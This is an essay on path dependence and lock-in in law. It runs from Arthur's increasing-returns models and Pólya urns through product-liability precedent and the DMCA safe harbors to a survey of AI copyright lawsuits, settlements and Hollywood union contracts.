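The economist W. Brian Arthur gives the simplest example in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Cars arrive on an island all at once, and drivers may use either side of the road. No driver prefers the left or the right, but each does better on the side that most others use. Some small event, perhaps a dog running into the road, gives one side a lead, and eventually everyone drives there. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it need not be the better one. After that, offering individual drivers a small reward to switch would probably achieve nothing.

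Economists say an option has increasing returns when it becomes more valuable as more people choose it. Arthur showed that increasing returns can override people's preferences. Suppose that half of all buyers prefer technology A, half prefer technology B, and they arrive in random order. Each buyer values the preferred technology 10 points above the other, and every earlier buyer of a technology adds 2 points to its value. If chance puts A six buyers ahead, its lead is worth 12 points, so from then on even buyers who prefer B choose A, and the lead can only grow.

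Paul David, an economic historian, made a similar argument in 1985 about the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the machines that most typists could use.

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) applied the idea to government. Pierson limits the term "path dependence" to processes in which each step makes further steps in the same direction more likely. Many social scientists use it to mean only that earlier events affect later ones, which is nearly always true and explains little. Pierson takes four causes of these self-reinforcing processes from Arthur: high set-up costs, skills that people gain through use, the benefit of doing what others do, and the wish to back the eventual winner.

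Pierson thinks politics is more prone to such processes than markets are. A company can make money by offering something better than the standard product, but few people profit directly from proposing a better statute. Politicians also tend to think only as far as the next election, and the people who design political institutions often deliberately make them hard to change.

### An urn with two balls

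Arthur's work drew on a mathematical model called Pólya's urn. Suppose an urn holds one ball for notice-and-takedown and one for the Canadian system, in which a provider only forwards the complaint. Each lawmaker in turn draws a ball at random, copies that system, and puts the ball back with another of the same kind.

The first lawmaker is equally likely to choose either template. If that lawmaker chooses A, the urn holds two As and one B, so the next lawmaker chooses A with probability 2/3. After three As in a row, the probability of another A is 4/5. The chance of three As in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four, so such a run would not be evidence that A was the better template.

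As the draws continue, A's share of the balls settles down, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* states that, starting from one ball of each kind, every final share is equally likely, so the average is 1/2. An early A raises that average because the share is a martingale, meaning its expected future value equals its present value (*Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition*, 2014). With two As and one B, the next draw raises A's share to 3/4 with probability 2/3 or lowers it to 1/2 with probability 1/3, which still averages 2/3. One early A therefore raises A's expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3, and three early As raise it to 4/5.

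The survey's formula also implies that A has a 3/4 chance of ending with the majority after one early A, and a 15/16 chance after three. Late draws matter far less. If the urn already holds fifty balls of each kind, drawing another A raises A's expected share only to about 50.5 percent.

Even after three early As, however, B's expected long-run share of the balls is still a fifth. Copying existing templates in proportion to their numbers usually leaves a mixture, so it can't explain why one template would take almost everything. For that, the majority template must be copied more often than its share of the balls would predict. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987) studied this more general kind of urn in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*. Suppose the probability of copying a template is proportional to the square of its number of balls. With two As and one B,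 the probability of another A is then 4/5, and with four As and one B it is 16/17.

*The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* describes a proof that if a bin's pull on new balls grows as its ball count raised to any power above 1, one bin eventually gets every new ball. If the power is below 1, the shares even out, whichever bin led early. Which pattern lawmaking resembles depends on the field. A rule that most countries have adopted might have extra pull where global platforms want one procedure everywhere and press the remaining countries to adopt it, and less where its failures become more visible as it spreads.

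The urn model leaves out a great deal, including that legislators read the laws they copy, can write a third template, and can repeal laws they have passed. It shows that a rule could become dominant without being better than its rival, but not that any particular rule did.

### Reasoning by analogy

Early decisions tend to reinforce themselves most strongly in common-law countries, where judges decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. Hathaway argues in *Path Dependence in the Law* that each decision therefore makes a similar next decision more likely.

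In Thomas v. Winchester (1852), Winchester, a drug manufacturer, sold a jar of belladonna, a poison, labeled as dandelion extract. It passed through two dealers before it reached Mary Ann Thomas, who took some and became seriously ill. At the time, a manufacturer was usually liable for carelessness only to its own customer, and Thomas had never dealt with Winchester. New York's highest court made an exception because a mislabeled poison endangers human life.

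Lawyers then had a reason to compare other products with the poison. The same court accepted the comparison for a painter's scaffold and a large coffee urn, but not for a steam boiler. In MacPherson v. Buick (1916), a man who had bought a new car from a dealer was injured when a wooden wheel broke. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that anything likely to endanger people if carelessly made counts as dangerous, and that Buick was liable. This in effect turned the exception into the rule, which later courts applied to products generally. From the 1960s, many courts stopped requiring proof of carelessness.

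Over more than a century, a rule about one druggist's mistake spread to nearly every industry. It spread because the reason for the rule, the danger to someone who had no contract with the maker, applied equally to cars. Judges in the same cases also used analogy to escape the older limit on liability, even though that limit had plenty of precedent behind it too.

Precedent can still slow a correction. According to *The Path Dependence of the Law*, judges who see nothing new in a case have little need to justify following an earlier decision, so they may fail to notice that conditions have changed. Bell argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that how hard a rule is to remove depends largely on how many other parts of the law rest on it.

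### Systems, supporters and ready-made wording

Compliance systems also help to preserve rules, since platforms can cheaply reuse them for new kinds of complaint. The need to coordinate helps rules last too. The history article *Path Dependence* explains that nobody still uses the early railways' original equipment, but the standard gauge, the distance between the rails, has survived. Wheels must fit the track, and railways almost never replace both at once. Similarly, a host that invented its own complaint form would receive many notices that didn't fit it, because senders' software produces them in the usual format.

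However, the money people have spent complying with a rule helps it last only if they want to keep it. Internet providers were glad when Cox ended the liability that had made their notice systems necessary.

Support from organized groups that benefit from a rule is probably a stronger protection. Online platforms have resisted copyright owners' demands for a general duty to keep removed material from being reposted, while copyright owners have little reason to accept the heavier penalties for false notices that users' advocates want. Each group can usually block the other's changes in Congress, and the notice-and-takedown procedure has stayed essentially as it was in 1998. People whose lawful posts are removed have much less influence, since most lose one video or picture and have no reason to form a lobby.

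Rules are easier to copy once they have been drafted. A legislator who borrows the wording of an existing statute, as the sponsors of the NO FAKES bill did, gets text that courts have already interpreted and companies already understand. Expectations can also make copying more attractive. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that lock-in can become more likely when people correctly anticipate what others will choose. A company that expects every country to adopt takedown rules may build for them before any law requires it, and then argue that new laws should match what it has built.

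### Unrepresentative first cases

An early rule may also fit later cases badly. Schauer argues in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* that making rules while looking at a real dispute is often a weakness of the common law, though lawyers have traditionally praised it. A judge's rule will cover a whole class of future disputes, but the judge sees only one in detail and may take it to be typical.

Schauer relies on psychological research about three habits of judgment. People overestimate how common something is if an example comes easily to mind, as when someone buys hurricane insurance the week after a hurricane. They also stay too close to the first number or example they see, even after a warning. And they focus on the features that the first example made prominent. Judges must also decide the case in front of them, so they may choose whichever rule gives the right result there.

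In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), an Alabama official had won a large libel verdict over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. The Supreme Court responded with a rule that makes it very hard for public officials to win libel suits. Schauer doubts that the same justices would have written it without those facts, and notes that no other country adopted it in the next forty years. In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), the Court set standards for expert testimony in general while deciding a case about an expert who blamed a manufacturing defect for the failure of a bald, badly repaired tire.

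Precedent can then entrench the mistake. But Schauer also thinks courts may change good rules too often, because people litigate the 1 percent of cases in which a rule works badly and judges rarely see the other 99 percent. The bias he describes can therefore make rules either more or less stable.

Schauer's evidence is suggestive but not strong. He concedes that his examples may be unrepresentative, and most of the psychological research did not test appeals judges who had read briefs from several sides. Legislatures can also mistake an unusual case for a typical one when they act after a shocking event, as Schauer acknowledges with Megan's Law, which followed the murder of a seven-year-old girl. Schauer and Zeckhauser later found this problem common in rules that governments write in advance, because notorious events often prompt those rules.

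Alicia Solow-Niederman's *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* applies Schauer's argument to the 14 private lawsuits over generative AI pending in American courts on October 1, 2023. Most of them involved intellectual property, and all but three were in the federal court district that includes San Francisco and Silicon Valley. Many of the plaintiffs were well-known authors, artists or large companies. People with other complaints about AI, or without the money to sue, had little influence on the first rulings.

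In one of the 14, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator. The complaint showed a generated picture of two soccer players with blended arms, an unnaturally bent leg and a blurred Getty watermark. Solow-Niederman worries that such a strange picture could sway a judge on copyright, even though the watermark matters mainly to Getty's trademark claim, which none of the other suits included. A broadly worded ruling would then affect image generators that don't produce such pictures.

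Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in 2020 for using its summaries of legal points to train a search engine for lawyers. The search engine returned lists of sources rather than written answers, but Solow-Niederman expected the ruling to influence chatbot cases anyway. The ruling could also lead a developer it did not cover to settle or abandon a project.

Her example of an early case with lasting effects is Zeran, whose reading of Section 230 still guides other courts. But she also cites the legal scholar Eric Talley, who concluded in 1999 that the conditions under which judges would simply follow one another are implausible in most situations. His conclusion is a reason to expect judges to notice differences between cases, at least when the losing side has good lawyers to point them out.

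Solow-Niederman recommends narrower rulings and more lawsuits, so that no single case dominates. Many more lawsuits have followed, but film studios, music publishers and newspapers brought several of the most prominent ones, and more suits from the same industries will do little to make the facts before the courts representative.

### Rules that stayed narrow, failed or gave way

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 had several advantages that should have made it influential. Songwriters and music publishers had sued Sony over digital tape recorders, and the music and electronics industries negotiated a settlement that Congress enacted. Manufacturers had to include a system that prevented people from making copies of copies, and to pay royalties on recorders and blank media. In return, consumers could tape music at home for private use without risking a lawsuit.

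The Act is still law, but Congress wrote it for a particular kind of machine and largely excluded computers. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that it did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player that copied songs from a computer. Two years later the same court refused to let Napster rely on it. Digital tape never became popular, so few companies built anything around the Act. Section 512, by contrast, applied to functions such as hosting and linking, so it covered YouTube from the site's launch.

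The Stop Online Piracy Act, introduced in the House in 2011, never became law. It would have let the government seek court orders requiring internet providers to block foreign piracy sites. In its first version, copyright owners could also send notices to payment and advertising companies, which would have had five days to cut off an accused site unless the site sent a counter-notice. The drafters had clearly borrowed from Section 512, and the film and music industries supported the bill.

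Companies and volunteer projects that had grown under the safe harbors organized against the Stop Online Piracy Act. On January 18, 2012, the English-language Wikipedia shut down for a day in protest, and within two days congressional leaders had postponed both the bill and its Senate counterpart. This fits the theory that early rules last when they create powerful defenders, since those who relied on the older rule feared the new one. But the bill may also have failed simply because it was badly designed. Security engineers had warned that its blocking method would interfere with efforts to make internet addresses more secure.

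Website blocking itself survived. A British court had already ordered it in 2011, and in January 2025 Zoe Lofgren, who had helped lead the House opposition, introduced a narrower American blocking bill.

The Copyright Alert System shows how easily a private rule can end. Five large internet providers agreed with film studios and record labels to warn subscribers whose connections had been used to share pirated files. After several alerts, a provider could slow a subscriber's connection or make them read a page about copyright, but the agreement did not require providers to close accounts. The system began in 2013 and ended in January 2017, when a film industry lawyer said it was not equipped to deal with persistent infringers.

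No statute or court had adopted the system, and nobody outside the agreement had much reason to defend it. The copyright owners may also have thought they could do better in court, since BMG had won its $25 million verdict against Cox at the end of 2015. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it.

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive displaced a rule that had looked much more secure, the E-Commerce Directive's protection for hosts. It removes that protection, for copyright only, from large platforms that organize and promote users' uploads. Without a license, such a platform is responsible for infringing uploads unless it can show that it made its best efforts to get one and to block works that copyright owners had identified, and that it removed reported copies and tried to keep them from returning. Newer, smaller services have lighter duties. Poland challenged the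 blocking requirement as a threat to free expression, but the EU's highest court upheld it in 2022 on the condition that filters do not block lawful uploads.

Three things made this change possible. The music industry had campaigned for years against what it called the "value gap", the difference between what platforms earned from music and what they paid for it. YouTube, the largest company, already used Content ID, so lawmakers could point to a working alternative. And the EU could change the rule for one kind of service and one kind of claim and leave the rest as it was. The idea that had come partly from American copyright law thus lost much of its influence over copyright in Europe, while the Digital Services Act kept it for other illegal content.

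### How to tell lock-in from other explanations

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think people claim lock-in far too readily. They argued, for example, that the evidence for a keyboard better than QWERTY was weak. In Pierson's summary, their broader critique depends on whether anyone could have avoided the mistake. If people chose as well as they could with what they knew, it makes little sense to call the result inefficient. If they knew of a better option that was worth the cost of switching, somebody could usually profit by switching, so such mistakes should be rare. A FindLaw reference article accordingly limits "lock-in" to cases in which a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching would not cost much.

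Pierson replies that nobody can patent a legal institution or collect the profits from improving one, so the market's remedy is mostly missing from politics. This is a good answer, and it applies to law for the further reason that the costs and benefits of changing a rule often fall on different people. Platforms might have to pay for a change that would mainly help their users, so a worse rule can survive even if the total benefit of replacing it would exceed the total cost. But the critics are right that anyone who alleges lock-in should be able to name the better rule.

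The following questions help to separate lock-in from copying a rule because it works, and from a common cause such as a shared problem or an older law:

1. Did the later lawmaker actually use the earlier rule? Without direct evidence of copying, a common cause is at least as likely.
2. Did lawmakers who could not have copied the rule arrive at it anyway? Germany's 1997 rule on hosts, for example, came before Section 512.
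3. Did the copier examine how the rule had worked, and change what had gone wrong? If so, the copying looks like learning.
4. Which better rule did people know about, and who says it is better? If nobody can name one, the old rule may have lasted on its merits.
5. What would it cost to leave the rule, who would pay, and has the cost grown since its adoption? A rising cost is the most distinctive sign of lock-in.
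6. Has anyone with influence tried to change it, and what stopped them?

Different parts of one law can last for different reasons. The basic takedown procedure in Section 512 has probably lasted mostly on its merits, since copyright owners and online services both told Urban and colleagues that they could not do without it. The weak penalty for false notices is more likely to have lasted because of lock-in. Critics have proposed specific alternatives, but the people who would benefit most are too scattered to press for them.

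## What have the creative industries' AI disputes settled so far?

Section 512 came out of several years of lawsuits and negotiation, and most disputes over AI in publishing, music, film and news are still going on. Courts have ruled in some, others have ended in a payment or a license, and the Hollywood strikes of 2023 ended in union contracts. The courts have settled less than the number of lawsuits suggests. The only US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training did so in a case about a search engine for lawyers.

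### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto had the idea for Ross Intelligence during an IBM competition. They wanted lawyers to be able to type a research question in ordinary English and get back the passages from court opinions that answered it. The company had about ten million opinions to search, all free of copyright, but it lacked a large set of examples showing which passages answer which questions.

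Editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, write headnotes, which are short summaries of single points of law, and link each one to the passage it summarizes in a court opinion. Ross Intelligence hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 memos, then trained its own program on them. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers turned thousands of headnotes into questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to that headnote. Ross's finished product showed lawyers only passages from opinions.

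Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit. To decide whether a use is fair, a court weighs its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge hearing the case in a Delaware trial court, decided in 2023 to leave much of that analysis to a jury. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes.

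Bibas thought that two factors favored Ross, because headnotes are not very creative and Ross did not show them to its customers. He gave more weight to purpose and market effect. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that earlier courts had excused copying as a hidden step in building a product when it was necessary to innovate, for example to make software compatible, and that Bibas saw no such need here. He also found harm to two markets, one for legal research and one for headnotes as training data. The second market counted even if Thomson Reuters had never sold headnotes for training, because the law also protects potential markets.

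On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright protection, and that Ross's use was not fair use because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. The evidence of competition was strong, since Ross had run advertisements comparing its product with Westlaw and some law firms had switched.

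According to the opinion, Ross's AI was not generative, meaning that it created no new text. Lawyers still expect the reasoning to come up in the generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Judges in those cases can decline to follow it, because the Third Circuit's decisions bind federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. The OpenAI cases are in New York, and many of the other large suits are in California.

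*First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists other differences between Ross and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, not all of which help the AI companies. Copyright protects a novel more strongly than a summary of a legal rule, so a novelist has a stronger starting position than Thomson Reuters did. But a novelist will find it harder to prove competition, because nobody designs a chatbot to replace one particular book.

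People already disagree about what the ruling means. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) interprets it as a rule that training is unfair wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. That is much broader than the court's summary, which rests on direct competition and a similar purpose. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) takes the copyright owners' side. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. This objection has some force for headnotes, since Thomson Reuters tells its editors to generally follow the court's language.

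The same appeals court had ruled more favorably to a copier in April 2026, when it refused to block UpCodes, which publishes building codes online, from using copyrighted technical standards. It found this use transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, thought the decision might help AI developers, though perhaps less than they hoped. The two decisions suggest that the court cares more about what a product competes with than about whether it uses new technology.

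Ross asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, and they refused on December 2, 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). Ross's lawyers plan to petition the Supreme Court, which accepts only a small fraction of such requests.

### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

The two best-known rulings on chatbots came from the federal trial court for San Francisco and Silicon Valley in June 2025, two days apart. Both judges held that training a language model on books was highly transformative and, on the facts before them, fair use. They disagreed about pirated copies and harm to the book market.

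Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which trains the Claude models. Anthropic had bought many printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It had also downloaded more than seven million files from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup considered each kind of copying separately and ruled that training was fair use. Scanning the printed books was also fair use, because Anthropic destroyed each paper copy and kept one digital copy in its place. Keeping the pirated files in a permanent, general-purpose library was not fair use, even though Anthropic had used some of them for training. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, so Alsup did not rule on that question.

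In Kadrey v. Meta, thirteen authors sued over Meta's Llama models. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, but Judge Vince Chhabria held that the downloading was fair use because Meta did it to train a model. He judged the downloads by their eventual purpose, so the source of a copy matters much less if the training is fair. Alsup judged the download by itself, so under his approach a developer that pirates a book commits a wrong that later training can't cure.

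Chhabria was much tougher on market harm. He wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases, because a model can produce competing books in a tiny fraction of the time a human author needs. Readers might buy a machine-written thriller or gardening guide instead of a human one, even if it copied no sentences. Mass Law Blog's *Kadrey v. Meta* calls this theory "market dilution" and says it has no counterpart in the statute or earlier cases. Alsup had dismissed a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because one person with a chatbot can produce far more commercial text than a class of schoolchildren could.

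The authors still lost, because they had barely raised the theory and offered almost no evidence for it. Meta showed that releasing its model had not affected their sales. According to Mass Law Blog, a better-prepared author would have to prove that the model can write full-length works in the same genre, that such works reach the market in quantity, that readers choose them over the author's, and that the lost sales are measurable. The author would also have to show that the model's advantage came from training on copyrighted books rather than public-domain ones. This may be the hardest step, because if a model trained only on lawful material would have flooded the market just as badly, the infringement did not cause the author's loss.

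Chhabria refused to count lost training fees as harm because he found the argument circular. An owner can always claim a lost fee if the law assumes that the use required one. Bibas had accepted a version of the lost-fee argument in Ross. The U.S. Copyright Office also leaned toward counting lost fees in a May 2025 report, reasoning that AI companies' existing deals showed that a working market for licenses could exist. The Trump administration fired the head of the Office the next day without explaining why.

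Judges have not settled the licensing argument. If appeals courts accept it, each license will slightly weaken the next fair use defense, because it will be further evidence of a market. Copyright owners would then have reason to sign even cheap licenses, and a developer that bought one would be helping the plaintiffs who sue its competitors. This would be an example of the self-reinforcing process that Pierson describes.

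Both rulings have limited legal effect. Trial court decisions don't bind other judges, and because Kadrey was not a class action, Chhabria's ruling applies only to the thirteen authors who sued. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, noted in July that nobody had filed an early appeal of the fair use ruling and that a trial on other issues was pending. The remaining dispute concerns Meta's use of file-sharing software, which can upload pieces of a book to strangers while it downloads the rest.

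The larger test is before Judge Stein in New York, who is handling a dozen combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and on November 6 Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) saw a consensus developing among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. Ross does not really contradict that, since its program had one narrow use. But the consensus rests on very few rulings, and in one of them Judge Chhabria agreed with it and still expected most developers to lose.

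### Who is responsible for what a model writes?

Many plaintiffs also complain about what models produce. In March 2026 the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO asked Judge Eumi Lee in California to rule that Anthropic had infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and by reproducing them in its answers (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). At a hearing that autumn, Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

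The two sides had settled one part of this dispute much earlier. Under an agreement that Lee approved in January 2025, Anthropic must keep the filters that stop Claude from reprinting lyrics and apply them to new models. If the publishers report that a filter has failed, Anthropic must investigate promptly. The agreement did not resolve liability, and it protects only these publishers' songs. It shows how a notice procedure can work when there is no stored file to take down, with the company fixing a filter instead.

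The strength of evidence about an AI's outputs depends heavily on who typed the prompt. According to McKool Smith, Anthropic worries that the publishers will mix answers to ordinary users with answers to prompts the publishers' investigators wrote to extract lyrics. Disney and Universal have an easier case against the image generator Midjourney, because their complaint relies on pictures ordinary users made, such as one of the cartoon ogre Shrek as a 1950s greaser. A company can more plausibly blame its users for an output that takes deliberate effort to get than for one that a simple request produces.

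Two European courts reached very different conclusions within a week of each other in November 2025. In London, Getty Images had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim over training because it could not show that any of it took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the finished model was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model does not store the photographs it learned from. She later gave Getty permission to appeal.

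Getty won a small part of its trademark claim because some versions of the model had produced images with imitations of Getty's watermarks. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) presents this as a liability that model providers cannot shift to their users. That is fair, but the judge described the finding as "historic and extremely limited in scope", since it concerned older versions and a small number of images.

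A court in Munich ruled on a claim by GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, after simple prompts led ChatGPT to reproduce much of the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The judges concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics and that this counted as copying, even though the lyrics exist only as numerical settings spread through the model. They also held that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the answers. EU law permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, but the court held that this permission does not cover a lasting copy inside the model.

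The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The London judge had no evidence that the model contained Getty's pictures, while in Munich the model reproduced the lyrics nearly intact. The judges also applied different laws. Still, a developer that sells one model throughout Europe has to plan for the stricter ruling. The Munich decision came from a court of first instance, so it can't settle the law even in Germany.

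A Hungarian case could settle how copyright law applies to AI training and chatbot output across the EU. Like Company, a news publisher, sued Google after its Gemini chatbot summarized one of the publisher's articles. In April 2025 the Hungarian court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, asking whether training counts as copying, whether the data mining exception covers it, and whether a chatbot's provider is responsible when a user's prompt leads it to reproduce protected text. The Court of Justice's answers would bind national judges in all member states, including those hearing any appeal in the GEMA case.

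### The Bartz settlement

Alsup's ruling on the pirated library led to the largest known copyright payout in US history. He allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone whose registered books were in two of the pirate collections, which greatly increased Anthropic's financial risk. Under the statutory damages range available to the jury in the Cox case, the company could have owed about $375 million to $75 billion for the roughly 500,000 works the settlement covers. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work before lawyers' fees. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to Mills.

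The settlement covers far fewer works than there were files, because many files were duplicates and only books registered with the Copyright Office within certain time limits qualified. Authors who never registered, including many foreign and self-published authors, received nothing. Section 512 likewise benefited mainly people who already knew how to use the copyright system.

Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files and the copies it had made from them, except any it must legally preserve as evidence. It did not have to delete or retrain any version of Claude. The settlement releases Anthropic only from claims over its past conduct with the listed books. It does not license future training, and authors can still sue over Claude's output.

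The settlement sets no precedent, and it ended the case before an appeals court could review either half of Alsup's ruling. Its influence comes from its price. McKool Smith notes that Anthropic could probably have bought the books for far less than the settlement's $3,000 each and then trained on them legally, at least in Alsup's view. A developer that reads the ruling this way will buy books, or at least keep proof of purchase. That helps used book sellers but earns authors very little, since one copy is enough to train any number of models.

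### Music licenses

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three major record companies, sued the music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Their lawyers had prompted the generators with the decade, subject, genre and artist of famous recordings and received songs that strongly resembled the originals. The labels later added a claim that Suno and Udio had bypassed YouTube's technical controls on copying.

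That claim depends on whether the digital lock on YouTube's videos controls access to them or only prevents copying, because the DMCA forbids people to break only the first kind. Udio argued that the lock must be a copy control because anyone can watch a YouTube video. Universal answered that the lock keeps unauthorized programs from reaching the videos, which would make it an access control. The argument matters well beyond music because, if breaking an access control is a separate wrong, a developer might be liable for how it obtained its training material even if training on it was fair use.

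Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, before any ruling on fair use. According to McKool Smith, the two agreed to create a new service in a "licensed and protected environment", but the public terms left it unclear what "protected" meant. Udio promptly stopped users from downloading the songs they had made, then briefly allowed downloads again after they complained. Warner settled with Udio and Suno in November and planned to launch music-making platforms with them, PYMNTS reports. Suno said it would replace its models with licensed ones, let only paying users download songs, and cap the number of downloads. Artists would decide whether users could generate music with their names and voices.

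The most interesting part of these deals is the download limits, which no court had ordered. No court has held that music can infringe merely by being abundant if it copies nothing. But songs that stay inside one application can't flood the streaming services, so the labels' contracts partly remedy the kind of harm that Chhabria described and the thirteen authors could not prove.

These settlements cover only their signatories. In late August 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) still listed two of the three major companies as suing Suno and one as suing Udio. McKool Smith wondered how much of the settlement money would reach musicians. In November, the Chicks and 15 other plaintiffs joined songwriter Jason Isbell's class action against Suno, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*. The suit makes no copyright claims, probably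 because labels and publishers own many of the copyrights. The musicians rely instead on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their names and voices, and on an Illinois law that restricts the collection of biometric data.

Licenses can also carry duties that continue after the sale. Reddit sells its users' posts as training data, and according to Mass Law Blog, companies that pay receive a signal when a user deletes a post so that they can stop using it. This gives users some control that they would not have over a scraped copy, although they took no part in negotiating the licenses. Reddit is also suing Anthropic for allegedly taking posts without paying. Because users keep the copyright in what they write, Reddit is relying on its terms of service and other state-law claims.

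### Union contracts

Hollywood's writers went on strike in May 2023 and its actors in July, mainly over pay from streaming and the use of AI. The Writers Guild of America settled with the studios in September, after 148 days, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, settled in November, after 118 days. Both unions bargained over what studios may do to the people they employ, and neither asked a court or Congress to define an AI company's duties.

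Under the writers' contract, AI cannot be a writer, and text it generates does not count as literary material or source material. This protects writers' pay, because studios pay less for rewriting a script than for writing an original one. Without the rule, a studio could have a chatbot produce a poor first draft and hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require it. If the studio gives a writer material that AI produced, it must tell the writer.

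The two sides did not resolve their disagreement over training. The Guild reserved the right to argue that using its members' scripts to train a model is illegal, and the studios conceded nothing. The western branch of the Guild later asked a court for something the union had failed to get from the studios. It joined a brief in the Ross case with the AI Coalition for Data Integrity, arguing that unlicensed training destroys licensing markets and dilutes the market for original work.

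Studios have their own reason to keep human writers: anyone might be able to copy a film that no person wrote. The Copyright Office does not register works made purely by AI, and the Supreme Court declined to review that position in March 2026, as Mills reports. The writers' clauses therefore probably restrict the studios less than they seem to, which may help explain why the studios accepted them.

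The actors' contract covers digital replicas in much more detail, with rules that depend on how the studio makes them. If the studio scans an actor who is working on a film, it must give 48 hours' notice and get the actor's consent. The consent must be clear and conspicuous and include a reasonably specific description of the intended use, so a general clause deep in an employment contract is not enough. When the replica performs in that film, the studio pays the actor for the days the work would have taken in person. If the studio builds a replica from old footage, without the actor's participation, it also needs consent, but the two sides negotiate the fee freely. Consent can remain binding after the actor's death. If the actor never gave it, the estate or the union decides.

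The contract exempts ordinary editing and uses that free speech law protects, such as satire. It is weakest on "synthetic performers", characters that resemble no real actor. A studio that wants to use one in a human role must notify the union and bargain over compensation, but it does not have to reach an agreement. The clause also gives little protection to an actor whose past performances helped train the model, unless the studio used the actor's name in a prompt and a recognizable facial feature appears in the result.

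Video game performers struck separately, from July 2024 to June 2025, and ratified their contract in July 2025. It also requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas. During a strike, performers can suspend their consent to the creation of new material with their replicas, a right that the film contract lacked. Without it, a company that already had a replica of a performer's voice could keep producing new dialogue during the strike, which would weaken the union's main means of enforcing the rest of the contract.

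A union contract can address new problems much sooner than a statute can, but its protections are easier to lose. The writers' 2023 agreement ran until May 1, 2026 and the actors' until June 30, so the unions had to defend their AI clauses in bargaining less than three years after winning them. The contracts also bind only the companies that signed them, not a model developer such as OpenAI or a stranger who clones an actor's voice at home, which is why SAG-AFTRA also supports the NO FAKES bill.

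### The devices these disputes produced

Several of these devices are older than the disputes that made them prominent. The opt-out, for example, comes from the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive. Publishers wanted to charge for data mining, while researchers and technology companies wanted it to be free. Under the compromise, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for mining unless the owner has reserved the right. For online material, the owner must make this reservation in a machine-readable form. Scientific researchers may ignore the reservation.

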